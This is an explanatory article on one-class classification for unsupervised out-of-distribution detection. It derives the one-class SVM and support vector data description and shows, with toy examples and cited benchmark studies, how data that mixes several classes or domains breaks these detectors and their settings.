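# One-class classification for unsupervised out-of-distribution detection, and its trouble with multi-class and multi-domain data

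## The task: recognising the unfamiliar from normal examples alone

In one-class classification, a machine learning model learns from examples of one kind only and then decides whether new inputs belong to that kind. The training examples are called normal, or in-distribution (ID), data. An input of a kind absent from them is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the model should flag it. Engineers use the approach to detect machine faults and inspect products, and researchers use it for OOD detection in general. Much of the published evidence comes from normal data of a single category. The same methods often do much worse when the normal data mixes several categories or sources.

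### Why a model needs to reject inputs

An ordinary classifier cannot reject an input as belonging to none of its classes. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, a survey of the field, give the example of a classifier trained on fruit and vegetables, which will wrongly label a cat as one or the other. The classifier's confidence gives little warning of such errors, because neural networks tend to give confident outputs for inputs far from their training data, as Tax (2001) noted in *One-class classification*, a doctoral thesis from Delft. *BootOOD* (2025), which proposes a detector for image classifiers, reports the same problem in recent networks and mentions autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as settings where such errors are dangerous.

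Training a two-class classifier to separate "normal" from "everything else" requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, which often nobody has. A factory can easily record a machine running normally, but to record its faults, as Tax points out, someone would have to wreck the machine in every possible way. In medicine, patients with a known diagnosis are easy to list, but the other patients in the database cannot serve as counter-examples if nobody has tested them. Some kinds of input do not exist yet, and Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2024) give a future epidemic as an example in *Critical Review for One-class Classification*. Even when a few outliers are known, they may not represent the rest. According to *Out-of-distribution II*, a tutorial from the bank research group RBC Borealis, classifiers trained directly on example outliers work badly in practice because the examples do not cover the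 full range of possible outliers.

That last point has an exception. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) trained a two-class network to separate one category of photograph from random photographs of unrelated things. With only 64 of these random images, it beat the best earlier methods on a standard ImageNet test. They suggest that each natural image supplies many examples of what is not normal because it contains detail at many scales, and performance dropped quickly when they blurred the random images. They do not offer this as a general solution, and on handwritten digits a model that enclosed the normal data tightly did better than the two-class network. The case for learning from normal data alone is therefore strongest where varied outliers are not readily available, as with machine faults, and weaker for everyday photographs.

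### What "one class" means

A one-class classifier is trained only on normal data and then accepts or rejects new inputs. The set of inputs it accepts is called its acceptance region.

The idea of one-class classification predates the term. Khan and Madden trace "single-class classification" to a 1975 paper by Minter. Both they and Tax credit the current term to Moya and colleagues, who published *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications*, a study of radar images at Sandia National Laboratories, in 1993. However, Hayashi and colleagues found "one-class classifier" in a 1989 conference paper by Hush.

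One reason many neural networks fail at this task, according to the radar paper, is that they use open decision boundaries. A straight line between apples and pears divides the plane into two unbounded halves, so every object counts as one fruit or the other. A one-class classifier needs a boundary that closes around the data.

The word "class" is used inconsistently. In the opening example of Tax's thesis, the "one class" consists of apples and pears together, and the outliers are other fruit, rotten fruit and dirt, so a class is whatever the user wants to accept, however mixed. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) uses the term more narrowly. It starts from open-set recognition, in which a model sorts inputs into K known classes and rejects unknown ones, and treats one-class classification as the extreme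 case where K is 1. From here on, a class is a category of content, such as "cat" or "screw", and normal data may contain one class or many.

OOD detection has two versions, which differ in whether the training examples have class labels. In the supervised version they do, and the detector can use the labels, for instance by training a classifier and flagging any input whose highest class probability is low. In the unsupervised version, the training examples are known to be normal but have no class labels. Any supervised problem becomes unsupervised if the user discards the labels, and *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark of detection methods, notes that anomaly detectors can do OOD detection in this way. Pooled training means fitting one detector to all the unlabelled examples together.

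### Several classes or several domains

Normal data can mix several classes or several domains. Classes differ in content. If the normal data consists of photographs of dogs and trucks, an example from *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection* (2021), the detector should accept both and reject, say, a cat. A domain is a source or style of data. If the normal data consists of chest X-rays of healthy people from two hospitals with different scanners, the content is the same but the images differ in contrast and grain. The detector should accept healthy lungs and reject diseased ones, whichever scanner took the image.

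A detector trained on several classes must accept very different content, and one trained on several domains must ignore large differences in appearance while still responding to a small difference in content. Whether X-rays from a third hospital count as OOD depends on the detector's purpose. They may count as OOD for a check on image quality, but they should not for a diagnosis of lung disease. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) therefore sorts changes in the data into semantic and non-semantic ones only relative to a specified context. Training data without labels does not supply that context.

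### From features to a decision

A detector works on features, the numbers that represent an input. For a piece of fruit, they might be weight and width; for an image, they can be the raw pixel values or numbers that a neural network computes from them. Each input is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Detection relies on what Tax calls the continuity assumption, that nearby points represent similar things. It also needs features that differ between normal and OOD inputs. If an apple and a wax apple have the same weight and width, no boundary based on those two features can separate them.

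The detector computes an anomaly score from the features, and this score should be higher the less normal an input looks. The detector accepts inputs that score at or below a threshold and flags the rest.

Suppose 20 normal test inputs have scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD inputs have scores 9.5, 15.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. Two measures summarise how well the scores separate the two groups.

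- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random normal one. There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs to compare. The OOD input has the higher score in 9 + 15 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 82 of them, so the AUROC is 82%. A detector that guesses would get 50%.
- FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. Here 95% means 19 of the 20, which puts the threshold at 19. Three of the five OOD inputs fall below it, so the FPR95 is 60%.

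The same detector can score respectably on AUROC and poorly on FPR95, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while FPR95 measures performance at a single strict threshold where the detector wrongly flags few normal inputs.

Both measures need OOD examples, which is awkward for a method that exists because such examples are missing. With normal data alone, a user can estimate how many normal inputs the detector will wrongly reject, but not how many OOD inputs it will wrongly accept. A detector that accepts everything makes no mistake of the measurable kind. To exclude it, Tax assumes that outliers are spread evenly over the part of the feature space under consideration, with constant density c. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an input x is normal:

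p(normal | x) = p(x | normal) · p(normal) / [p(x | normal) · p(normal) + c · p(OOD)]

Only p(x | normal), the density of the normal data at x, varies with x on the right-hand side, and the fraction increases with it. Ranking inputs by this density is therefore the same as ranking them by how likely they are to be normal. The same assumption, that outliers are evenly spread, means that the share of outliers falling into a region is proportional to its volume, so the best acceptance region is the smallest one that holds the required share of normal data. The two classical methods, the one-class support vector machine and support vector data description, draw a boundary directly, without first estimating the density. If the real outliers are not evenly spread, some other region would do better, but identifying it requires examples of them.

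### Three ways to test a detector

Researchers usually take OOD test examples from labelled datasets. A common choice is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

In a one-vs-rest test, one class is normal and all the others are OOD. The researcher trains on aeroplanes alone, for example, tests on all ten classes, repeats this with each class as the normal one, and averages the ten AUROC values. In 2020, Ruff and colleagues called this the litmus test in virtually all deep anomaly detection papers at leading conferences. Because the normal data never includes more than one class, a high score doesn't show how a method would handle aeroplanes and cats together. *Sub-clusters of Normal Data for Anomaly Detection* (2020) objected that a single normal class may make the task too easy, and *What is Wrong with One-Class Anomaly Detection?*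 (2021) argued that a boundary drawn around diverse classes becomes loose and lets anomalies through. High scores may not even reflect learning from one class alone. Hayashi and colleagues examined the top nine algorithms on the CIFAR-10 version and found that all nine relied on outside images as outliers or on networks already trained to tell many classes apart.

A leave-one-class-out test reverses this setup, treating nine classes of CIFAR-10 as normal and the tenth as OOD. The detector has to handle a mixture of normal classes, though researchers disagree about whether the tenth class should count as OOD when the other nine are normal. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) uses a variant with five normal classes and five OOD classes, on the grounds that in practice both normal and OOD data contain several classes.

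The remaining design treats one dataset as normal and another as OOD, for example CIFAR-10 as normal and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, as OOD. The normal data again contains many classes, but the two datasets differ in much besides subject matter, so a detector may succeed by picking up image style. *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* questions the practical relevance of such tests for this reason and recommends tests in which the images differ in meaning. An AUROC from one of these designs is therefore weak evidence of performance on the others, even when the method and the normal images are the same.

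### Two discs

A toy dataset illustrates the problem of mixed normal data. Each normal point has two features, and the points are spread evenly over two discs of radius 1, centred at (-5, 0) and (5, 0). The discs can stand for two classes or two domains. The detector receives the points without labels showing which disc each came from.

Suppose the anomaly score is the distance from the mean of the training data. The mean lies at (0, 0), in the middle of the gap, so normal points score between 4 and 6. OOD inputs from a third disc of radius 1 around (0, 0) score between 0 and 1, so they all look more normal than any normal point, and the AUROC is 0%. If the score is instead the distance to the closest training point, the same OOD inputs score at least 3, while new normal points score close to 0 if the training set is large. The AUROC rises to 100% on the same data, so the fault was in the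 method.

If the third disc is moved to (5, 0.5), it covers much of the right-hand normal disc. Many OOD inputs then have the same two features as normal ones, and no score computed from those features can tell them apart. A third feature might separate them, if one exists and the detector uses it.

Real images can resemble either case. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) ran leave-one-class-out tests with three simple detectors, including one based on distance to nearby training points. On the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, 43% of the results fell below 50% AUROC, meaning the detector ranked the held-out class as more normal than the normal data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, only 3% did. They also found that 76% of an image's nearest neighbours belonged to a different class in CIFAR-10, compared with 24% in Fashion-MNIST. Features from a network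 trained only on the normal images did not help with CIFAR-10.

Reversing the score does not solve the problem, because some held-out classes come out above 50% and others below, and a user does not know in advance which kind of OOD input will arrive. Ascárate and colleagues conclude that a stronger detector would not make the test good evidence of general ability. Their experiments cover only raw pixels and one kind of learned feature, however, and classes that overlap in those may be well separated in the features of a network trained on a large and varied collection of images. A low score on mixed normal data may therefore reflect the method, the task or both, and how much each contributes has to be determined for each method and kind of data.

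## The one-class support vector machine

The one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM) is one of the two classical methods that draw a boundary around normal data directly. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) derived it from the support vector machine, a standard method for separating two labelled classes, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. The "support" in the title is the region where data from a distribution can occur. In a technical report with the same title, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) described the goal as finding a simple region such that a new normal input falls outside it with probability at most ν (nu), which the user sets in advance.

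The acceptance region of an OC-SVM can consist of several separate pieces, so the normal data need not form a single group, despite the name "one-class". Mixed data still causes trouble, because the same kernel width and value of ν have to suit every class and domain, and the user has to choose both without outliers to test them on.

### Similarity and the Gaussian kernel

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice for the OC-SVM is the Gaussian kernel:

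k(x, y) = exp(-γ d²)

Here d is the distance between x and y, and γ (gamma) is a positive number that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical inputs have similarity 1. With γ = 0.1, inputs one unit apart have similarity 0.90 and inputs five units apart have similarity 0.08. A larger γ gives a narrower kernel, in which only closer neighbours count as similar.

A kernel k(x, y) also equals a dot product φ(x)·φ(y), where φ maps each input to a vector in a new space, usually one with far more dimensions. An algorithm that needs only dot products can therefore work in the new space without computing φ. A flat boundary there can correspond to a curved boundary in the original feature space, or to several closed curves.

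For the Gaussian kernel, φ(x)·φ(x) = 1, so every mapped input lies at distance 1 from the origin. All similarities are positive, so the angle between any two mapped inputs is less than 90 degrees. The mapped data therefore lies in one patch of a sphere, and a flat surface can always separate that patch from the origin.

### Separating the data from the origin

An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes with a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in any number of dimensions. The OC-SVM has only one set of examples, so it separates them from the origin. The origin is a sensible stand-in for everything else because an input unlike all the training data has a similarity close to 0 with every training point, just as the origin has a dot product of 0 with every vector.

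A hyperplane consists of the points z for which w·z = ρ, where the vector w sets its direction and ρ (rho) its offset. Its distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The OC-SVM makes this distance large while keeping most of the n training points on the far side. A few may fall short, and the slack ξᵢ (xi) records by how much point i does so. The training problem, called the primal problem, is to choose w, ρ and the slacks that minimise

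½‖w‖² - ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ - ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training point.

The first two terms push the hyperplane away from the origin, and the third penalizes each point left on the origin's side. A small ν makes that penalty large.

To solve the problem using similarities alone, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to the first constraint for each point and a multiplier βᵢ ≥ 0 to the second. This gives the Lagrangian:

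L = ½‖w‖² - ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ - Σ αᵢ (w·φ(xᵢ) - ρ + ξᵢ) - Σ βᵢ ξᵢ

At the solution, the derivatives of L with respect to w, ρ and each ξᵢ are zero. The three conditions that follow are:

- w = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ), so w is a weighted sum of the mapped training points.
- Σ αᵢ = 1, so the weights add up to 1.
- αᵢ + βᵢ = 1/(νn), so no weight can exceed 1/(νn).

Substituting these conditions into L removes w, ρ and the slacks. What remains is the dual problem, which is to choose the weights that minimise

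½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ αᵢ = 1.

The OC-SVM distributes a total weight of 1 over the training points so that the weighted points resemble one another as little as possible. Points near the edge of a group tend to get some weight, and points deep inside it tend to get none because they resemble many others. The points with non-zero weight are called support vectors.

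For a new input x, the detector computes its weighted similarity to the support vectors:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

The one-class SVM accepts x if g(x) ≥ ρ and rejects it otherwise, so ρ - g(x) is an anomaly score with a threshold of 0. Any support vector whose weight is strictly between 0 and the cap lies on the boundary, so ρ equals the value of g there.

Two special cases connect the OC-SVM to other methods. When ν = 1, the cap is 1/n, so every point must have weight 1/n, and g(x) becomes the average similarity to all the training data. Apart from a constant factor, this is the classical kernel density estimate, which estimates a density by placing a small bump on each data point. With a Gaussian kernel, the OC-SVM gives the same boundary as support vector data description, which encloses the data in a sphere and is the subject of the next section.

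### What ν controls

The cap on the weights makes ν an upper bound on the share of training outliers, which are normal training points that end up outside the boundary. Such a point has positive slack, which forces βᵢ to be 0 at the solution, so its weight equals the cap of 1/(νn). Since the weights add up to 1, at most νn of the n training points can reach the cap.

The same cap also makes ν a lower bound on the share of support vectors. The weights must sum to 1 and none can exceed 1/(νn), so at least νn points must have nonzero weight. With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05, for example, the cap is 0.02, so at most 50 points are outliers and at least 50 are support vectors. Schölkopf and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the shares of outliers and support vectors both approach ν as the training set grows.

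Schölkopf and colleagues illustrated the property with a one-vs-rest test on the US Postal Service collection of 16 × 16-pixel handwritten digits, using the digit 0 as the normal class. They set γ to 1/128, a value others had commonly used for ordinary classifiers on these images.

| ν | Support vectors | Training outliers | New zeros accepted | Other digits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 49% | 44% | 0% |
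| 5% | 6% | 3% | 91% | 7% |

Both rows satisfy the two bounds. The stricter setting's tighter boundary rejected all the other digits, but it also rejected more than half of the new zeros.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Schölkopf and colleagues fitted one OC-SVM with ν = 5% to the 2,007 test images, which include all ten digits, to find badly written or mislabelled ones. The images it ranked as most unusual were mostly of these kinds. However, the researchers added ten features to each image to encode its class label, so this was not pooled training in the sense used here, where the data have no class labels. They reasoned that they could not find mislabelled digits without the labels, since a well-written 4 labelled as a 9 is an ordinary image.

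### Two separate groups and one width

The two discs from the previous section show how the acceptance region depends on γ. If each disc shrinks to a single point, half the training data sits at (-5, 0) and half at (5, 0). By symmetry, each location gets half of the total weight.

A normal input at (5, 0) has similarity 1 with its own group and exp(-100γ) with the other, which is ten units away. Its score is g = ½(1 + exp(-100γ)), and since it lies on the boundary, this is also ρ. The midpoint (0, 0) is five units from both groups, so its score is g = exp(-25γ). The detector rejects the midpoint only if

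exp(-25γ) < ½(1 + exp(-100γ))

With u = exp(-25γ), this becomes u⁴ - 2u + 1 > 0. The left side factors into (u - 1)(u³ + u² + u - 1), and u is less than 1, so the condition is u³ + u² + u < 1. This holds when u is below about 0.544, which means γ is above about 0.024.

With γ = 0.01, the midpoint scores 0.78 and the two classes score 0.68, so the detector rates the empty middle as more normal than either class. With γ = 0.1, the midpoint scores 0.08 and the classes 0.50. The detector then rejects the whole vertical line through the midpoint, because every other point on that line is even further from the data. This splits the acceptance region in two, even though the training data had no labels.

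With a very small or very large γ, the OC-SVM reproduces the two detectors that the previous section tried on the discs. When γ is very small, exp(-γd²) is close to 1 - γd², and g(x) becomes a constant minus γ times the squared distance from the weighted mean of the training data. Inputs then rank by their distance from that mean, the score that had an AUROC of 0% on the discs. When γ is very large, the nearest training point dominates the sum, and inputs rank by their distance to it, the score that had an AUROC of 100%.

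With a very narrow kernel, different training points have almost no similarity to one another, so the dual problem gives each the same weight, 1/n, and ρ is also about 1/n. Almost any new input, normal or not, scores below ρ, so the detector accepts all its training data and rejects nearly everything else. AUROC does not reveal this problem, and the ν bounds don't either, because both still hold, with no training outliers and 100% support vectors.

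### A rare class and one value of ν

The second setting, ν, causes problems when the classes differ in size. For example, 1,000 training points might form two groups, a common one with 950 points and a rare one with 50, or 5%. The groups are so far apart that the similarity between them is practically 0. The points within each group are again identical, so their similarity is 1.

Let A be the total weight of the common group and B that of the rare group. The dual problem is to minimise ½(A² + B²) with A + B = 1, which is best done by giving each group half the weight. But each of the 50 rare points can have a weight of at most 1/(1000ν), so B cannot exceed 0.05/ν. An even split therefore needs 0.05/ν ≥ 0.5, or ν ≤ 0.10.

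When ν is above 0.10, B stays at its limit and the common group gets the rest. With ν = 0.20, for example, B is 0.25 and A is 0.75. A point in the common group then has g = 0.75, which is also ρ. A point in the rare group has g = 0.25, which is below ρ, so the detector rejects the entire rare group.

This result is within the bound set by ν. The user allowed up to 20% training outliers, and only 5% of the training points are outliers, but they make up one whole class. The overall share of rejected normal inputs looks fine, and finding the problem would require class labels. The failure may again not show up in the AUROC, because a rare normal input with g = 0.25 still ranks well above a distant OOD input with g close to 0.

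With K far-apart groups, the same calculation shows that the detector rejects a group once ν exceeds K times the group's share of the data. For ten groups, one of which holds 1%, the limit is again 0.10. If all groups are the same size, the limit is 1, which ν cannot exceed, so no group is rejected. In this idealised setting, the limit depends on how small a group is relative to the average, rather than on how many groups there are.

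In a similar case from the 2001 paper, a two-dimensional toy dataset had a few extra points in one corner, which had almost no influence on the boundary at ν = 0.5 and γ = 2. Either lowering ν to 0.1 or narrowing the kernel to γ = 10 brought them inside the boundary. The effect of the narrower kernel fits the rule for K groups. Under a narrow kernel, a large spread-out group behaves like many small ones, which raises K and therefore the value of ν at which the detector drops the corner points. Judging a value of ν therefore requires knowing the kernel width.

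### How users choose the width

In ordinary classification, the user tries several values of γ and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on held-out examples of both classes. Without outliers, the user can measure how often the model wrongly rejects normal examples, but not how often it wrongly accepts outliers. A kernel that is too wide may cause the second kind of error.

Many users therefore rely on a rule of thumb, such as deriving the width from the median distance between pairs of training points. In the two-point illustration, slightly more than half of all pairs have one member in each group, so the median distance is 10. Depending on the version of the rule, γ is then 1/(2 × 10²) = 0.005 or 1/10² = 0.01. Both are below 0.024, so the detector accepts the midpoint. With more than two equally common classes, pairs from different classes form an even larger majority, and the rule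 measures the gaps between classes instead of the spread within each class.

A second rule rescales each feature to a similar range, then sets γ to 1 divided by the number of features. The rescaling can shrink the gap between groups. In the two-point example, dividing the horizontal feature by its interquartile range (the distance between its first and third quartiles) puts the groups 1 unit apart instead of 10. The detector then needs γ above 2.4 to reject the midpoint, but the rule sets it to 1/2.

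A more careful procedure uses held-out normal data to choose the kernel width. The user starts with a wide kernel, narrows it step by step, and stops before the share of rejected held-out inputs rises clearly above ν. This favours the tightest boundary that still accepts new normal data. It can find two separate groups if they are similar in size and spread, but works less well if they differ.

Suppose neighbouring points are 0.1 apart in a compact group and 2 apart in a loose one. A kernel with γ = 50 suits the compact group, where it gives neighbours a similarity of 0.61. But a new input in the loose group, 1 unit from its nearest neighbours, has a similarity of about 10⁻²² with them, so the detector rejects it. Lowering γ to 0.125 gives neighbours in the loose group a similarity of 0.61, but an input 1 unit outside the compact group then has a similarity of 0.88 with the group's edge.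 That input probably does not belong to the group, because it is ten times the usual spacing away. An input 1 unit outside the loose group is only half a spacing away and may well be normal, yet it gets a similar score or a worse one. No single threshold on the score can therefore reject the first input and accept the second.

The held-out check also does not reveal this compromise. If the two groups are equally common, the narrow kernel fails the check because it rejects about half of the held-out data, so the user settles for the wide one. If the loose group makes up only 5% of the data and ν is 0.10, the narrow kernel can pass even though it rejects the whole loose group.

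Changing the kernel does not easily solve the problem. In *One-Class SVMs for Document Classification*, Manevitz and Yousef (2001) tried several kernels and several ways of turning text into features on Reuters news stories. They found the OC-SVM quite sensitive to both choices, in ways they said were not well understood.

### Distances between inputs with many features

The width becomes harder to set as the number of features grows, because the distances between inputs become more similar relative to their average. Suppose each input has D independent features, each normally distributed with variance 1. The squared distance between two random inputs then averages 2D, with a standard deviation of √(8D). With two features, the average and the standard deviation are both 4, so some pairs are much closer than others. With 3,072 features, the number of raw pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the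 average is 6,144 and the standard deviation is only 157, or 2.6% of the average.

A fixed γ of 0.5 would then give almost every pair a similarity of exp(-3072), which a computer rounds to 0. Setting γ to 1/3072 avoids this, but about two-thirds of all pairs then have a similarity between 0.129 and 0.142. A gap of 10 units in one feature, the same as between the two toy groups, adds only 100 to the squared distance, which is less than the amount it typically varies by chance.

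Real pixels are far from independent, since neighbouring ones tend to have similar colours. Distances between images therefore vary more than this calculation suggests, and the OC-SVM can work on small, simple images such as the postal digits. For more complex images, practitioners usually first compute a smaller set of more informative features, as later sections describe.

### The OC-SVM in comparison with other detectors

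Two studies show how much the choice of settings matters on real data. One tuned each method using outliers, and the other did no tuning.

Swersky's (2018) University of Alberta master's thesis, *A Study of Unsupervised Outlier Detection for One-Class Classification*, compared 11 methods on 433 datasets, 400 of them small variants drawn from one image collection. One method was support vector data description with a Gaussian kernel, which is equivalent to the OC-SVM. Swersky ran one-vs-rest tests, and also leave-one-class-out tests on datasets with at least three classes. For each method, he chose the settings with the best AUROC on data that included outliers.

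With this help, the Gaussian-kernel method ranked first by AUROC in both designs. A single Gaussian density, which assumes one cluster, fell from second place to eighth when the normal data became mixed. On the Iris flower data, its AUROC dropped from 0.98 to 0.82, while the kernel method's dropped from 0.98 to 0.97. A well-chosen width therefore lets the method handle several classes, though the task can still become harder. On a dataset of satellite measurements, the kernel method's AUROC dropped from 0.96 to 0.85, and that of a much simpler score, the distance to the nearest training points, dropped from 0.96 to 0.84.

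In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*, Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024) tested 33 detectors on 52 tabular datasets. They averaged each detector's AUROC over a range of plausible settings rather than tuning it. For the OC-SVM, they fixed γ at 1 divided by the number of features and varied ν from 0.5 to 0.9.

They then grouped the datasets by which detectors did well on them. On 17 "local" datasets, the best detectors were those that compare a point with its immediate surroundings. Bouman and colleagues link local anomalies to normal data with several clusters of different density. On the "global" datasets, anomalies lie in regions that are sparse by the standard of the whole dataset. Some of the mean AUROC values were:

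| Detector | All datasets | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | 0.770 | 0.646 | 0.849 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.743 | 0.693 | 0.782 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.755 |
| OC-SVM | 0.723 | 0.573 | 0.813 |

The extended isolation forest, the best detector overall, cuts the data at random and scores a point by how few cuts are needed to isolate it. The OC-SVM was competitive on the global datasets but not far above chance on the local ones.

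The grouping exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because Bouman and colleagues formed the groups from the detectors' results. But two of the datasets differ by design. Goldstein and Uchida had built both for an earlier comparison, using the same collection of handwritten digits recorded with an electronic pen. In the first, one digit is normal and the anomalies come from the other nine. In the second, nine digits are normal and the anomalies are ten examples of the remaining one. The OC-SVM's AUROC was 0.87 on the first and 0.47 on the second, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The nearest-neighbour score reached 0.98 on both, so the second task was feasible with the features provided. The second dataset has only ten anomalies, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

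The OC-SVM's settings are a more likely cause of its poor results on the local datasets than clusters of different density. Differences in density cannot fully explain the results, because the nearest-neighbour score also applies the same measure of distance everywhere, and it did best on these datasets. At ν between 0.5 and 0.9, the cap on the weights is so low that the OC-SVM can leave out any cluster much smaller than average. The kernel width probably matters too. The OC-SVM becomes the kernel density estimate at ν = 1, so at such high values of ν the main remaining difference between the two is likely to be the kernel width, and the kernel density estimate did much better on the local datasets. Bouman and colleagues did not vary γ, so their results cannot confirm that the width matters.

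Bouman and colleagues also fitted the detectors to data that already contained the anomalies, which made up more than 30% of some datasets. This differs from one-class training and may have hurt the OC-SVM. In two datasets where the normal class was more varied than the anomalies, they swapped the labels. They held that anomalies should be the more varied class, although this can be false when the normal data is mixed.

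Swersky's results show what the method can do when its settings are chosen using outliers, which users of one-class classification lack. Bouman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Soenen and colleagues that compared six detectors on 16 datasets. The OC-SVM came last unless it had a substantially larger set of labelled examples for tuning than the others.

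## Support vector data description

Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses the normal data in the smallest ball and rejects whatever falls outside it. Tax and Duin introduced the method in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (1999). Their fuller account, *Support Vector Data Description* (2004), applies it to artificial and real data and covers the use of known outliers. The underlying geometric problem is much older. *A Mathematical Optimization Approach to Multisphere Support Vector Data Description* (2025) cites an 1857 note in which J. J. Sylvester asked for the smallest circle around a set of points.

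With a Gaussian kernel, SVDD gives the same detector as the OC-SVM. Without a kernel, its acceptance region is a single ball, so when the normal data forms separate groups, the region also covers the gap between them. This version still matters because Deep SVDD, the subject of the next section, draws such a ball around features learned by a neural network.

### The smallest enclosing ball

The ball has a centre a and a radius R. The map φ and the kernel k are the same as for the OC-SVM. Without a kernel, φ(x) is simply x, and k(x, y) is the ordinary dot product. The training problem is to choose a, R and the slacks ξᵢ that minimise

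R² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) - a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training point.

The slack is the amount by which a point's squared distance from the centre exceeds R². For example, a point 7 units from the centre of a ball of radius 6 has a slack of 49 - 36 = 13. The constant C sets the penalty for leaving points outside.

With multipliers αᵢ ≥ 0 and βᵢ ≥ 0 for the two constraints, the Lagrangian is

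L = R² + C Σ ξᵢ - Σ αᵢ (R² + ξᵢ - ‖φ(xᵢ) - a‖²) - Σ βᵢ ξᵢ

Setting its derivatives with respect to R², a and each ξᵢ to zero gives three conditions:

- Σ αᵢ = 1, so the weights add up to 1.
- a = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ), so the centre is a weighted mean of the mapped training points.
- αᵢ + βᵢ = C, so no weight can exceed C.

The terms in R² and ξᵢ then cancel, which leaves Σ αᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) - a‖². Inserting the formula for a gives the dual problem, which is to choose the weights that maximise

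Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) - Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σ αᵢ = 1.

This quantity is the weighted variance of the mapped points, so SVDD puts its weight on points that lie as far apart as possible. To test a new input x, the detector computes its squared distance from the centre,

‖φ(x) - a‖² = k(x, x) - 2 Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

and rejects x if the result is greater than R². The last term is the same for every input, so the detector needs to compute it only once.

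Tax and Duin originally took the derivative with respect to R instead of R². That gives R(1 - Σ αᵢ) = 0, which does not force the weights to add up to 1 if R is 0. Chang, Lee and Lin corrected the derivation in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description* and worked out when the problem arises. With n training points, any C below 1/n makes a radius of 0 optimal, and the detector rejects every input that does not map to the mean of the mapped data. The dual problem has no solution in this range, and users of the researchers' own software had run into this failure. Any C above 1 gives the same result as forbidding slack. Useful values therefore lie between 1/n and 1.

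### Which points fix the boundary

A training point's weight depends on its position relative to the ball:

- Points inside the ball have weight 0.
- Points with a weight strictly between 0 and C lie exactly on the surface.
- Points outside the ball have weight C.

Deleting the points inside the ball would not change it. The radius is the distance from the centre to any point whose weight is strictly between 0 and C. If no such point exists, an interval of radii can be optimal, but Chang and colleagues proved that the centre is always unique.

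Setting C = 1/(νn) gives the same cap on the weights as in the OC-SVM, so ν is again an upper bound on the share of training points that are outliers.

### When SVDD and the OC-SVM agree

Suppose k(x, x) equals a constant s for every input, as it does for the Gaussian kernel, where s = 1. The first term of the SVDD dual is then s Σ αᵢ = s, whatever the weights are. Maximising s minus the double sum is the same as minimising half the double sum, which is the dual problem of the OC-SVM. The constraints also match when C = 1/(νn), so both methods give the same weights, and the centre a equals the OC-SVM's vector w.

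The acceptance tests also match. Let g(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), as in the previous section, and let A stand for the double sum. SVDD accepts x if s - 2g(x) + A ≤ R², or equivalently if

g(x) ≥ (s + A - R²)/2

Support vectors with weights strictly between 0 and the upper limit lie on the boundary in both methods, so the right-hand side must equal ρ. Geometrically, all mapped inputs lie on a sphere around the origin, and a ball and a flat surface can cut the same cap from it. *Support Vector Novelty Detection* (Weinstein, 2009) explains that the equivalence holds for every kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs.

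SVDD and the OC-SVM are not equivalent with the ordinary dot product, because x·x grows with distance from the origin. In the first section's example of two discs centred at (-5, 0) and (5, 0), no straight line has both discs on one side and the origin on the other, because the origin lies between them. The OC-SVM's solution is therefore w = 0 and ρ = 0, which accepts every input, whereas SVDD still draws a closed boundary.

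### Two discs in one ball

The smallest circle around the two discs has its centre at (0, 0) and a radius of 6. It touches the data only at (-6, 0) and (6, 0). Each of these points gets weight ½, which puts the centre at the origin and gives R² = ½ × 36 + ½ × 36 = 36. If no slack is allowed, the circle is the same whether the discs hold equal numbers of points or one holds 95% of them, because only the outermost points determine it.

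The circle has an area of 36π and the two discs have a combined area of 2π, so the acceptance region is 18 times as large as the normal data requires. Worse, the anomaly score is the distance from the centre, so the origin gets the most normal score, although it is 4 units from the nearest normal point. Every input within 4 units of the origin, a region covering 44% of the accepted area, gets a more normal score than any normal input. OOD inputs from a disc of radius 1 around the origin therefore give an AUROC of 0%, as they did when the score was the distance from the mean.

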